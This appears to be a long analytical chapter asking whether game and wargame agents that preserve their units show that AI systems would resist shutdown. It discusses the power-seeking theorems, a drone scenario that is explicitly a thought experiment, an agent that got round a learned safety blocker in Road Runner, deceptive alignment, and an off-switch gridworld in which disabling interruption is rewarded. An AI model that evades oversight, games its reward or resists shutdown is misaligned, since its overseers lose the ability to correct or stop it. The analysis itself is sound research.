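*Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (Black and Darken, 2024) reports an early test on a board of ten by ten hexagons, with two to four units a side, one city and 30 phases. The baseline was a script called Pass-Agg, which goes on the offensive when its side is at least as strong as the enemy and otherwise heads for the nearest city. The script averaged 813.75 points over 1,000 games. An agent that saw the whole board averaged 1,095.6, and one with a compressed view centred on its own unit averaged 1,070.5.

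Black and Darken give no casualty counts, but if the rules were those of the dissertation, the maximum possible losses can be calculated from the scores. Holding one city for all 30 phases is worth 720 points and destroying four Red units is worth 400, so the maximum score is 1,120. The better agent fell short of that by about 24 points on average. Even if the whole shortfall came from damage to its own units, their combined losses were no more than about a quarter of one unit's strength. The script fell short by 306 points, though some of that may come from phases without the city or from Red units it failed to destroy.

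By that estimate, the agent preserved its units very well. But the score penalised damage, and every training and test game in this experiment began from the same position. As in SMAC's battles, the agent may only have learned one good sequence of moves.

Black and Darken also planned a hierarchy of agents. A commander would receive an overall objective, such as the highest score or the survival of every Blue unit, and pass down subgoals, such as adopting a defensive posture. Agents lower down would earn rewards for meeting their subgoals, whatever the effect on the final score. Staying out of danger could then be both a means to the commander's objective and something the unit is rewarded for, as tagging was in Capture the Flag. Black built a version for his dissertation, but initial tests showed no improvement in performance.

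### Rewards that favour survival indirectly

A reward can encourage agents to stay alive without penalizing losses. In *From Rules to Reasoning*, Straford, Reliford and Milligan trained teams of three drones to play capture the flag on a 20-by-15 grid. Each drone has 100 health points, loses 25 with every hit and never recovers any. It earns 5 points for each point of damage it does, 50 for destroying an opponent, and a further amount for every turn it survives.

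Straford and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that the trained drones learned to retreat when the situation called for it and survived better than drones that followed fixed rules. Pulling a damaged drone back could help the team win, as it does with damaged marines in StarCraft. But the drones also earn points for every turn they stay alive, so it is unclear whether they learned to retreat because it helps the team win or because it earns those points. Training a second team without the survival reward would show whether drones still learn to retreat when only winning is rewarded.

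In the NATO conference paper *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues trained agents to play the enemy so that military planners could see what a capable Red force might do to their Blue force and prepare for it. Chance and colleagues say they meant to reward the outcome rather than the method, so that the agent might find plans nobody had thought of.

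In the air scenario, which runs in a simulator called RET, Blue tanks advance on two bridges, protected by anti-aircraft missiles. Red has 20 units, including three strike aircraft, and must destroy the tanks before they capture the bridges. A Red unit gets 1 point for each Blue unit it destroys. Destroying all the tanks earns another point for every Red unit still alive. A small penalty at every step encourages the units to act quickly.

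There is no penalty for dying, but a unit that dies before the victory misses its reward. The electronic-warfare aircraft, for example, jams enemy sensors but can't destroy anything. If it could raise the chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.8 by a manoeuvre that was sure to get it shot down, the other 19 units would each gain an expected 0.3, or 5.7 in total, but the aircraft would lose an expected 0.5. If each unit learns from its own reward, the aircraft will learn to stay safe, even though this lowers the team's chance of victory. The SMAC agents didn't have this conflict because they shared a team reward.

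After 17,587 training games, the Red agent won 91 per cent of its test games, compared with 27 per cent for a human-written plan. Chance and colleagues watched replays and mapped the units' movements. They found that Red concentrated its forces to limit how many air-defence units could fire at them and protected its strike aircraft. It also held the aircraft that attack air defences at the edge of the missiles' range until all of them could strike at once. The agent lost points at every step it waited, so it had evidently learned that a joint attack was worth the delay. The delay may have saved aircraft, increased the damage to Blue, or both.

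Red's fighters also gathered in the south-west, where they shot down a Blue aircraft on its way to destroy a ground station. The station relays observations from a satellite, and Chance and colleagues conclude that the agent had learned to protect it because games went better when the observations kept coming. That would be a good example of an instrumental subgoal, since the agent got no reward for the station's survival. But the fighters earned a point for shooting down that Blue aircraft wherever it was going. One could test whether they were guarding the station by retraining the agent with the satellite switched off and seeing whether the fighters still gathered in the south-west.

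Red protected its strike aircraft but was not cautious overall. Chance and colleagues warn that a real commander might find the agent's risks unacceptable. They don't report how many units Red lost, so its 91 per cent win rate could include many victories in which it lost most of its force.

In their second scenario, Red defends a stretch of coast with a frigate, six F-35 fighters and four howitzers. It runs in Command: Modern Operations, a detailed commercial simulator that several armed forces use. A Red unit earns 5 points for an attack and 0.5 for a move. Victory earns 100 points, plus one for each time step left out of 10,800.

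A destroyed fighter can't attack or move, so here too survival has some indirect value, but the reward for speed is much larger. Losing a fighter to win 1,000 steps sooner gains 1,000 points, as many as 200 attacks. Red won 85 per cent of its games when the designers added a bonus for reaching situations the agent could not predict well. Chance and colleagues again report wins without losses.

### The comparison nobody made

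None of these six experiments trained an agent on victory alone and then counted its losses. Those that measured losses had also penalised them, so these wargames can't show that force preservation emerges in a realistic battle without such a penalty. An experiment that tests this may exist elsewhere in the military literature.

The OpSim commander would be a good starting point because Goecks and colleagues counted casualties on both sides. Researchers could train two more commanders with the same network and number of battles. One would earn points for hurting the enemy but lose none for friendly damage or losses. The other would be rewarded only for taking the objective.

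If Blue's losses stayed near 0.4 without the penalty, holding back the vulnerable units would have to help Blue win, perhaps because the tanks fight better without them. If losses rose to 3 or 4, the penalty would account for most of the caution. A win-only agent might also have higher losses because it fought badly, so the researchers would have to compare commanders with similar success rates. I expect some preservation would remain without the penalty, since a destroyed tank can't help take the objective, but probably less than the published agent showed.

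### AlphaDogfight and head-on attacks

For the AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had eight companies build programs to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat. According to Goecks and colleagues, the winning program, from Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force pilot flying in a virtual-reality simulator five to nil.

Heron's agent became known for flying straight at its opponent and firing its gun as the two aircraft closed. US pilots may not practise such attacks on each other because of the risk of collision. Neither the agent nor the human pilot could die in the simulator, so the risk of death there does not explain the difference between them. The pilot brought habits from real aircraft and from training rules that exist to keep people alive, while the agent had learned only from simulated fights.

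In a duel between two aircraft, winning nearly always means surviving, so a reward for winning already covers most of what self-preservation would require. The exception is a fight in which both aircraft go down, and there the scoring matters a great deal. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a head-on attack wins 60 per cent of the time, loses 10 per cent and destroys both aircraft in the remaining 30 per cent, while careful manoeuvring wins 70 per cent and loses 30. With 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for mutual destruction, the options are worth:

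head-on attack: 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5

manoeuvring: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

The agent should attack head-on. If mutual destruction counts as a loss, as it would for a pilot who wants to live, the attack is worth only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the agent should manoeuvre. An agent with very accurate aim might also prefer the head-on attack under either rule, because it usually hits first. Goecks and colleagues stress the precision of the agent's flying but don't give its reward, so its boldness is hard to interpret.

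Lockheed Martin's designers built some caution into their second-place entry. It switched between separately trained policies with different rewards, including an aggressive shooter and a conservative one, so when it took a safer shot, it was partly following its designers' idea of caution. Heron beat it in the final, which suggests that boldness was not a great disadvantage under the rules of the trials, but the two agents differed in too many other ways to attribute the result to how much risk they took. A fairer test would train one agent twice, changing only the score for mutual destruction, and compare the number of head-on attacks.

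### The drone that attacked its operator

The best-known story about a military agent and its human controller describes something that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. In Hamilton's account, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. The operator sometimes refused permission, which kept the drone from earning points, so it killed the operator. After further training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to give it orders.

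The Society published the story in its account of the conference, and news outlets around the world reported it as a real simulation. Hamilton then told the Society that he had misspoken. He said the story was a thought experiment from outside the military and that the Air Force had never run such a test, though he considered the outcome plausible. The Air Force also denied running one. People still cite the story as an experimental result, but it is not a documented case of agent behavior.

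As a thought experiment, the drone scenario illustrates a weakness in a reward. Suppose the drone gets 10 points for each site and the operator refuses three strikes in every ten. Removing the operator then gains the drone an average of 3 points for each remaining site. A 50-point penalty for killing the operator outweighs that gain when 10 sites remain (30 points) but not when 20 do (60 points). The penalty also doesn't protect the communications tower, because it covers only the one way of silencing the operator that the designers thought of.

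For a trained agent to behave like this, the simulation would have to include the operator as something the drone could attack, and let the drone keep scoring afterwards. The drone would also have to try the attack during training, or be able to predict the consequences. Even then, the drone in the story is removing an obstacle to earning points, as the hiders did when they locked away the ramps, rather than protecting itself.

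## Agents that stall, die on purpose or sink their own ships

Hamilton's drone was hypothetical, but several real programs have surprised their designers. One reportedly sank its own damaged ships, one died to replay an easy level, and one paused a game it was about to lose. Nobody had rewarded these programs for surviving or dying. They did what scored best, which sometimes meant losing a ship or a life.

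### Eurisko's fleets

Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford, stored its knowledge as rules of thumb, or heuristics, and could write and test new ones. It was not a reinforcement learner. In his 1983 paper *EURISKO*, Lenat explains how he used it to enter the July 1981 national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game.

Each player had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and the fleets fought in a six-round knockout tournament. Most of the battles were tactically trivial, so the better design usually won. Lenat typed in 146 concepts, such as armour and agility, and gave Eurisko a conventional fleet of 20 large ships to start from.

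Eurisko altered the design, simulated a battle between two fleets, and looked for differences between the winner and the loser. It turned these into possible rules, such as "more armour is better", and checked them against earlier battles. If several rules still fitted those battles, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others. It then used the rules that passed to limit which changes it tried next. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), which draws on an interview with Lenat, puts the total at about 10,000 simulated battles.

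The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 ships with one enormous gun each. Lenat describes how a typical battle went:

| | Eurisko's ships | Enemy ships |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 96 | 20 |
| After one exchange of fire | 81 | 15 |
| After two | 70 | 11 |
| After four | 46 | 1 |

Eurisko's side lost 50 ships and sank 19, but those losses were 52 per cent of its own fleet and 95 per cent of the enemy's, and the next exchange of fire finished the battle. The organisers restored the winner's fleet completely before the next round, so losing ships in a won battle did not weaken the fleet for later rounds. Parts of ships were expendable too. Most of Eurisko's ships carried a single laser that was useless in combat and was there only to absorb damage.

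The fleet did need one ship to survive. In a simulated battle, a losing fleet was reduced to a lifeboat so small and agile that the enemy could not hit it and so could never finish the battle. Eurisko made a rule of including such a ship, then designed another to destroy any that an opponent might bring. In the 1981 final, Lenat told his opponent that if he began to lose, he would leave only the unhittable ship in the front line, withdraw and repair the others, and in effect start the battle again, as often as necessary. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

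The organisers then banned repairs, which according to Lenat made the unhittable ship almost worthless. Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet in which most ships were very fast and had no armour. This is close to the test from the first section, where we change what winning requires and see whether preservation fades. Unlike the agents in the hide-and-seek and chess comparisons, Eurisko did not begin again from nothing. Johnson reports that the organisers announced the final rules only about a week before the tournament, and Eurisko relied on general heuristics from the year before.

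It is uncertain how much of this Eurisko did alone. Lenat went through its results every morning, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the 1981 win and the program 40. Eurisko's designs therefore don't meet the standard for unprompted behaviour as clearly as AlphaZero's play does, although Lenat says the program came up with all the innovative ones.

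### The ships that sank themselves

The best-known story about Eurisko, that its 1982 fleet sank its own damaged ships to stay agile, appears in neither Lenat's 1983 paper nor Johnson's article. In some retellings, the fleet destroys any ship that is slowing it down. In a more specific version, a ship fires on itself when damaged. Some retellings also claim that this trick let Eurisko reuse much the same strategy as in 1981, which is hard to reconcile with Lenat's description of two nearly opposite fleets. In any case, Eurisko only designed the fleets, and Lenat played the matches.

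The usual explanation makes sense if a fleet is only as agile as its least agile ship. As an invented example, suppose the enemy fires 60 shots per round, and one shot in six sinks a ship when the fleet is fully agile, but one in four does when a damaged ship holds it back. The fleet then loses 10 ships a round without the damaged ship and 15 with it. Sinking the damaged ship sacrifices one ship and saves five in the next round alone.

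So even a commander who wanted only to bring home as many ships as possible would sink it. If the story is true, it is an example of preserving the fleet as a whole, though it looks like the opposite if you consider only the ship that was sunk.

### Dying to replay an easy level

In the Atari game Road Runner, the player controls a bird that scores points by eating seed and loses a life if the Coyote catches it. One agent killed itself at the end of Level 1. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) explains that if the agent dies at exactly the right time, the game makes it repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more points than it can in Level 2. The paper credits earlier researchers with finding the exploit. Lists of misbehaving AI systems often include this agent, but say it killed itself to avoid losing in Level 2.

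They don't give the points for each level, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose the agent has three lives. Its first run through Level 1 earns 5,000 points, the part it can replay earns 3,000, and each life it spends in Level 2 earns 1,000, because it plays that level badly. Its options are worth:

go straight on: 5,000 + 3 × 1,000 = 8,000

die twice, then go on: 5,000 + 2 × 3,000 + 1,000 = 12,000

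Each time the agent dies early, it gives up the points it would have scored with that life in Level 2 and gets one replay instead. This raises its total score whenever the replay is worth more points, even though the agent gets no penalty for losing in Level 2.

If the agent learned to earn 6,000 points per life in Level 2, it would get 23,000 points by going straight on and only 17,000 by dying twice first. But an agent that keeps replaying Level 1 gets less practice at Level 2, so it keeps scoring low there. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum that a human player would never be stuck in. OpenAI Five kept avoiding the monster Roshan for a similar reason. Discounting probably makes the problem worse. With Saunders and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, a point 300 steps away counts for about a twentieth of a point now, so the agent has little reason to give up an easy replay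 for a long stretch of Level 2.

Saunders and colleagues tried to stop these deaths. A person watched the agent for four and a half hours and blocked any move about to get it killed on Level 1. They trained a second network to copy the person's decisions and take over the blocking. This worked at first, but after 16 million frames the agent began dying often again. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The second network apparently didn't classify this as dangerous because it didn't resemble the deaths in its training examples.

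The agent could learn this behavior without having a goal of dying. Random exploration occasionally led to a death that the second network failed to block. The agent then earned extra points, and training made the same moves more likely. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the training examples and retrained the second network. With the retrained network, the agent died about once every 10,000 frames, compared with once every 200 for an agent with no supervision.

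They also trained an agent that nobody blocked after the first stage. Its penalty for dying was larger than anything it could earn in a game. It died much less often than the unsupervised agent, but it never stopped dying. In a similar experiment with Pong, they traced the problem to forgetting. An agent that has learned to avoid a mistake stops seeing examples of it, and further training can erase what it learned. When they switched off learning and made the Pong agent always take its most probable action, it no longer attempted the mistake. An agent can therefore fail to protect itself even when its reward strongly favours doing so, and we can't tell from a high death rate alone which explanation is right.

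### The program that paused Tetris

Tom Murphy, a computer scientist, wrote a program that plays Nintendo Entertainment System games without knowing their rules. He described the method in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (2013), which he published on April Fools' Day but insisted was real work. In Tetris, the player loses when falling blocks pile up to the top of the screen. The program played badly and is famous for pausing the game just before it would have lost and leaving it paused.

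The console's 2,048 bytes of memory store facts such as the score, the level and the player's position. Murphy played each game for a short time, and the program looked for memory values that tended to rise as he played. It treated a rise in those values as progress, and its objective was neither to win nor to survive.

In Super Mario Bros., the level number falls when the player advances from World 1, Level 4 to World 2, Level 1. The program therefore looked for lists of memory locations that it could compare by their first entry, using the next entry only to break a tie. It found many and gave more weight to those that rose most from the start of Murphy's play to the end.

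To choose its next moves, the program tried sixth-of-a-second sequences of button presses. It followed each sequence with 40 continuations of up to about 13 seconds and checked which of the lists went up. A sequence got credit for continuations in which the lists rose but lost none for those in which they fell.

This suggests why it paused. If every way of continuing a nearly lost game of Tetris leads to defeat within a few seconds, after which the game resets the score, those continuations earn no credit. Pausing preserves the score and earns a little credit if any counter in memory is still running. The program also discarded the continuations with the worst total scores, which here would be the ones that resumed play, so once it had paused, it was unlikely to resume.

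To value survival, the program would have needed some way to tell that it was about to die, and it had none. Murphy notes that even Mario's death is not an obvious loss to it, because the memory hardly changes until the game sends Mario back to an earlier point. Unless its continuations were long enough to reach that reset, the program would have walked into enemies without detecting a loss.

Murphy's program also tended to wait when it was in no danger. Murphy sometimes found that nearly all the input sequences it was considering were to press nothing, because internal timers and the music position kept rising while Mario stood still. He had to limit how strongly the program could favour any one sequence. If losing a game raised the memory values it was built to increase, the same program would choose inputs that made the player lose.

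A losing Generals.io agent may stall because discounting makes a later defeat count for less. Murphy's program had no discounting and no representation of defeat, but its stalling would look much the same to someone watching.

### When running out of resources ends the run

Whether an agent in Road Runner or Tetris should try to survive depends on what it can still earn. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this relationship for an agent that has to stop when it runs out of resources. The paper builds on a model called the survival bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with uncertain payoffs. In a survival bandit, the agent also has a budget that grows with each gain and shrinks with each loss, and the run ends if the budget reaches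 zero.

The agent can't lose more than it has. With a budget of b, a payoff of R therefore changes its total by R or by −b, whichever is higher. The value of taking action a with budget b is:

q(b, a) = E[max(R, −b)] + Σ P(b′ | b, a) v(b′)

The first term is the average payoff of this round, with the loss capped. The second is the sum of the value v of each budget b′ the agent might have afterwards, weighted by its probability. It leaves out a budget of zero because a ruined agent earns nothing more. The cap makes gambling more attractive, but the risk of losing future rounds makes it less attractive, even though the agent gets no reward for survival itself.

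Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the balance depends on the budget and on how many rounds are left:

- With a large enough budget, the agent should choose the action with the highest average payoff, since ruin is no threat. The budget it needs for this shrinks as the end approaches.
- With a small budget and many rounds left, it should generally choose the action most likely to keep it going, even if another pays more on average.
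- With a small budget and few rounds left, it should gamble.

In one of their examples, an agent chooses between two coins. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability, so it pays nothing on average. An agent with no risk of ruin should always choose silver. The table shows the expected final wealth of an agent that starts with $1 and plays optimally after its first choice.

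| Rounds left | Gold first | Silver first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.50 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $6.875 | $6.50 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $11.00 |

In the last round, the agent that chooses gold is equally likely to finish with $11 or nothing, an average of $5.50. It can lose only the $1 it holds, although the coin nominally costs it $10. An agent with b dollars, where b is at most 10, finishes with an average of b/2 + 5 dollars if it chooses gold and b + 1 if it chooses silver, so it should choose gold only if it has less than $8.

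With ten rounds left, the agent that plays silver every time finishes with $11. If it plays gold first and wins, it has $11 with nine rounds to go and can finish with $20. But half the time gold ruins it at once, so starting with gold is worth only $10 on average. The nearly ruined agent should protect itself by playing silver, because it has nine more payoffs to collect if it survives.

A simplified version of the formula shows where the change comes. Suppose the safe action earns s and always keeps the agent going, while the risky one earns g on average after the cap and avoids ruin with probability p. If the remaining rounds are worth about V to any agent that is still playing, the safe action is better when:

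(1 − p)V > g − s

At a budget of $1, gold has a capped average of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = $4.50, which is $3.50 more than silver's $1. But gold also has a 50 per cent chance of losing the agent all its remaining rounds. If each of those is worth $1, the two coins are equally good when seven rounds remain after this one, and silver is better when more remain.

As in the dogfight example, boldness here comes from how the rules count the worst outcome, without any taste for risk.

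The cap also makes penalties less useful than designers might expect. Jarne Ornia and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that can give a moderate or an extreme answer to a user who will leave if too dissatisfied. The moderate answer has a 90 per cent chance of earning 10 points and otherwise loses 20, for an average of 7. The extreme answer has a 95 per cent chance of earning 10 points and otherwise loses 100, for an average of 4.5. But with only 10 points of goodwill left and one answer to go, the assistant can lose no more than 10, so the averages become 8 and 9 and it should give the extreme answer. Raising the penalty from 100 points to 1,000 would not change this. The designers would have to make a safer option more rewarding.

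In the military simulations, by contrast, a larger penalty for losing a unit always made the loss less attractive, because the agent's reward could keep falling. A designer who wants to discourage a losing agent from playing recklessly therefore has to check whether the agent will still be collecting rewards when the penalty applies.

These theorems describe the best possible play by an agent that knows all the odds, but they don't show that training would produce it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues note that their model leaves out learning. An agent trained by trial and error might go bankrupt so often early on that it never learns what the later rounds are worth.

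The researchers also gave the coin game to five language models, starting with $1. With three rounds and instructions to think for as long as necessary, all three reasoning models chose gold, while the two models without extended reasoning chose silver. With ten rounds, all five chose silver. The reasoning models also switched to silver in the three-round game when told to answer quickly.

The researchers present this as an illustration, not a statistical result. It fits the idea that models gamble because they calculate, whereas playing safe may just be a habit that suits most situations. The choice alone is weak evidence, though, because a model can choose correctly after calculating wrongly. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right coin but subtracted the full $10 for a loss, although it held only $1. By that reasoning, it should have chosen silver in the three-round game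 as well.

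## Whether preserving forces in a game implies resisting shutdown

People sometimes treat game-playing agents that protect their forces as small-scale versions of an AI system that resists being switched off. The reasoning has three steps:

- Agents trained to win keep their units alive because units help them win.
- Staying switched on helps with almost any goal.
- Trained agents will therefore tend to resist being switched off.

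AlphaZero is good evidence that agents can learn to preserve their units as a means to winning, although many other agents were rewarded for survival or had human games to copy. The claim that staying switched on helps an agent achieve its goal is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, applied to the running program. But even if both claims are true, it doesn't follow that an agent that preserves its forces will resist shutdown. AlphaZero learned what a rook is worth from millions of games, including many where one side had an extra rook, but it had no comparable experience of being switched off. An agent without that experience would have to work out that shutdown is bad for its goal, which takes knowledge that a board game doesn't provide.

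### A chess program's shutdown is not part of its game

Like the hide-and-seek agents, AlphaZero has no action that affects the computer it runs on, and no board position represents that computer. A deeper search wouldn't change this, because it would only reach later board positions. The chess robot in Omohundro's argument differs because its model of the world includes its own off switch.

Crashes during training wouldn't change this. Suppose the computer crashes in one game in ten, no matter which moves the program makes. If the training algorithm discards unfinished games, the crashes have no effect. If it counts them as losses, a move that would otherwise win 60 per cent of games wins 54 per cent, and one that would win 50 per cent wins 45 per cent. The first move still wins more often, so the program learns to play the same way.

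Training would have a different effect if the moves affected the chance of a crash. Suppose the stronger move wins 60 per cent of completed games and the weaker one 50 per cent, but the stronger move leads to longer games, which crash 25 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for the shorter games. The stronger move then wins 45 per cent of all games and the weaker one 47.5 per cent, so training favours the weaker move. The program would learn to avoid crashes without any concept of a computer.

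Training can directly teach an agent to avoid shutdown only if shutdowns happen during training, reduce its reward and depend on its actions. The game-trained agents in the earlier sections did not train under those conditions, so their habit of saving pieces or units is little evidence of how they would respond to an attempt to shut them down. One early group of StarCraft agents learned to give up control of its units.

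### What the power-seeking theorem proves

The best-known theorem on this subject assumes that shutdown is one of the agent's options. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study an agent that always acts optimally for its reward. The agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and one state can represent being switched off. The theorem concerns how often an action would still be optimal if the rewards were shuffled among the states.

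In the worked example, an agent can shut down, go left or go right. Each side has two rooms, and the four rooms are numbered 1 to 4 in the table.

| Where the agent is | What it can do from then on | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | Nothing else | 1/2 |
| Left, in room 1 | Stay in room 1, or alternate between rooms 1 and 2 | 7/12 |
| Right, in room 3 | Stay in room 3, stay in room 4, or alternate | 2/3 |

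Power here is the average reward per step that the agent could get by acting perfectly, averaged over many reward functions. The figures assume that each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and that the agent hardly discounts the future. After shutdown, the agent gets the shutdown state's reward, which averages 1/2. On the right, the agent can stay in whichever of two rooms has the higher reward, which averages 2/3. On the left, it can't stay in room 2, so if that room has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

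The theorem's symmetry condition requires the options on one side to contain a copy of the options on the other. Here, room 3 matches room 1 and room 4 matches room 2. Every path on the left then has a counterpart on the right, and the right has one more option, staying in room 4. If some set of rewards makes it best to go left, swapping the rewards of the matching rooms makes it best to go right. Going left is therefore the better choice for at most half of the shuffles.

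Exact copies like this are hard to find in realistic environments, so Turner and colleagues also prove a result for agents that care only about their long-run average reward. Such an agent heads for the state, or the cycle of states, with the highest average reward. Shutting down leaves it only one place to end up, while staying on usually leaves it many, so most shuffles make it best to stay on.

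They apply this to Pac-Man, a video game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and dies on touching a ghost. If a ghost is immediately to the left, going left ends the game at once, while the other directions lead to thousands of possible endings, so most reward functions make it best not to go left. This result uses the rules of Pac-Man but not its score, and most of the reward functions it counts have nothing to do with eating pellets. It also concerns death, which is a state inside the game, unlike switching off the console.

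What is true of most reward functions may not be true of a particular one. In chess, a player who keeps a rook can still lose it later, but a player who has lost it usually can't get it back. If we assigned rewards to final positions at random, keeping the rook would probably be best more often than giving it up, because it leaves more final positions within reach. But AlphaZero has one specific reward, under which giving up the rook is sometimes best. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random, but think it may be hard to find rewards that avoid bad forms of power-seeking.

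### From perfect agents to trained ones

No trained agent plays perfectly, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the result doesn't require perfect play. The paper considers any procedure that makes a choice based on settings, such as a reward function. A procedure is retargetable if changing the settings can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

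Their simplest example is a Pac-Man game with three possible endings: death, a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so an agent that picks the most valuable ending survives twice as often as it dies. More generally, if every setting that leads to death has n rearrangements that lead to survival, with no overlap between them, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death.

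The theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always chooses death, whatever its settings, because such a procedure is not retargetable. It also doesn't apply to agents that aren't capable enough. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with many rooms and few rewards, an older learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms has no effect on it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms are more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

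AlphaZero is in a similar position to DQN regarding shutdown, but for a different reason. We could change its training goal from winning to getting rid of all its pieces, as in suicide chess. But no reward for chess results could train it to protect its computer, because none of its moves can do that, however well it plays.

Whether "most goals" favour survival depends on which set of goals we count, as another example in the same paper shows. Suppose an agent in Montezuma's Revenge has five actions to choose from and will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. If we assign rewards at random to the first action, the agent usually does something else and dies, but if we assign them at random to the situations it could end up in, it usually climbs down and survives.

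In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to narrow down that set by considering only goals that fit everything the agent did in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that learned to reach the coin would behave the same as one that learned to reach the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

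Suppose a trained agent enters a completely new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Its training did not constrain the rewards of these new states, so we can swap them and still have a goal that fits the training. If a goal makes shutdown best, we can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. The agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the other repeatedly, so the new goal favours staying on. With n such states, each goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90 per cent if there are nine such states.

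The swap works only if the discounted number of visits to the place is greater than one. If an agent can get there in three steps and stay, the total is γ²/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. That is 8.1 when γ is 0.9 but 0.5 when γ is 0.5, so the proof would not cover an agent that discounts the future that heavily.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent has learned a goal, that its rewards can't be negative, and that no state from training can be reached from the new situation. Their weakest assumption seems to be that training picks at random among the goals compatible with it. The CoinRun agent learned something simple that carried over to new levels, rather than a random list of valuable places. If a chess agent had learned that checkmate is good, it would presumably assign the same value, perhaps zero, to every situation without a chessboard. It would then value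 all its options equally and have no reason to avoid shutdown.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes another way that training could lead to power-seeking. Suppose an agent has a broad goal its designers don't want and can predict that they would penalise bad behaviour. It behaves well to avoid the penalty, and the reward for behaving well strengthens the unwanted goal. Once it detects that training is over, it seeks power more openly. The agent would need some understanding of its training and its supervisors, which chess or Stratego would not give it.

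### Objections to the theorems, and a partial reply

Gallow argues that convergence is weaker than Bostrom supposed, partly because of the bias against chance mentioned in the first section. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, outcome D for certain, or an even gamble between B and C, and values each outcome at a random number from 0 to 1. The gamble is worth the average of two random numbers, which is less likely to be extreme than a single one, so it is the best option about 29 per cent of the time instead of a third.

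An agent that stays switched on has more plans available, so more of its possible best plans begin with staying on. But those plans may also leave more to chance, which can count against staying on. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow named these two opposing biases and said he had no idea which would be stronger in the example a critic had raised. Critics replied that his simplest model involves only one decision, so it leaves out the reason power is useful, which is that it puts an agent in a better position for later decisions.

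In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad raises five challenges to the theorems and argues that the theorems do little to support the claim that AI threatens human existence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he argues that the case for danger needs a strong version of the convergence thesis and that none of the leading defences establishes it. The strength of the thesis matters for shutdown because an agent might have some reason to stay on but a much stronger reason to let its operators switch it off, for instance if resisting would hinder or defeat its goal.

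Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees with the critics that the existing theorems assume too much about agents' goals and the situations they face. But he points out that Gallow and Thorstad mainly find that convergence lacks support and don't show that it is false. He then gives a more general definition using decision trees, in which an agent with randomly chosen goals moves through choices and chance events to a final outcome.

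By this definition, power is useful for a wide range of goals, but Tarsney also proves that in many situations we can't say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. Comparing options by power is more informative when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, because an option that lets it bring about any outcome it likes serves its goal at least as well as any other, whatever that goal is. A program that could at most delay its shutdown by a few minutes has far less power than that.

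A related paper, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If correct, this would weaken another part of Bostrom's thesis, but it wouldn't directly affect the argument about shutdown. All of these arguments concern agents that could act to prevent being switched off, so settling them would not show what a chess program had learned.

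### Agents trained with an off switch

Some researchers have put the off switch inside the environment. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, which DeepMind published in 2017, is a set of small tasks on a grid. In one, an agent walks down a corridor to a goal and may be stopped on the way. It can first take a detour to press a button that disables the interruption. The designers want it to leave the button alone, but its reward includes no penalty for pressing it.

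Suppose the goal is worth 50 points, an interrupted run earns nothing, and interruptions happen half the time. Going straight to the goal is then worth 25 points on average. If the detour to press the button uses up 5 points but prevents interruption, pressing it first is worth 45. An agent that learns from its total reward therefore has an incentive to press the button, just as a hider has an incentive to lock a ramp. Some learning algorithms instead estimate what a route would be worth if nobody interrupted, and these give the agent no such incentive. DeepMind tested two standard learning agents on the whole set of tasks and found that neither solved it satisfactorily.

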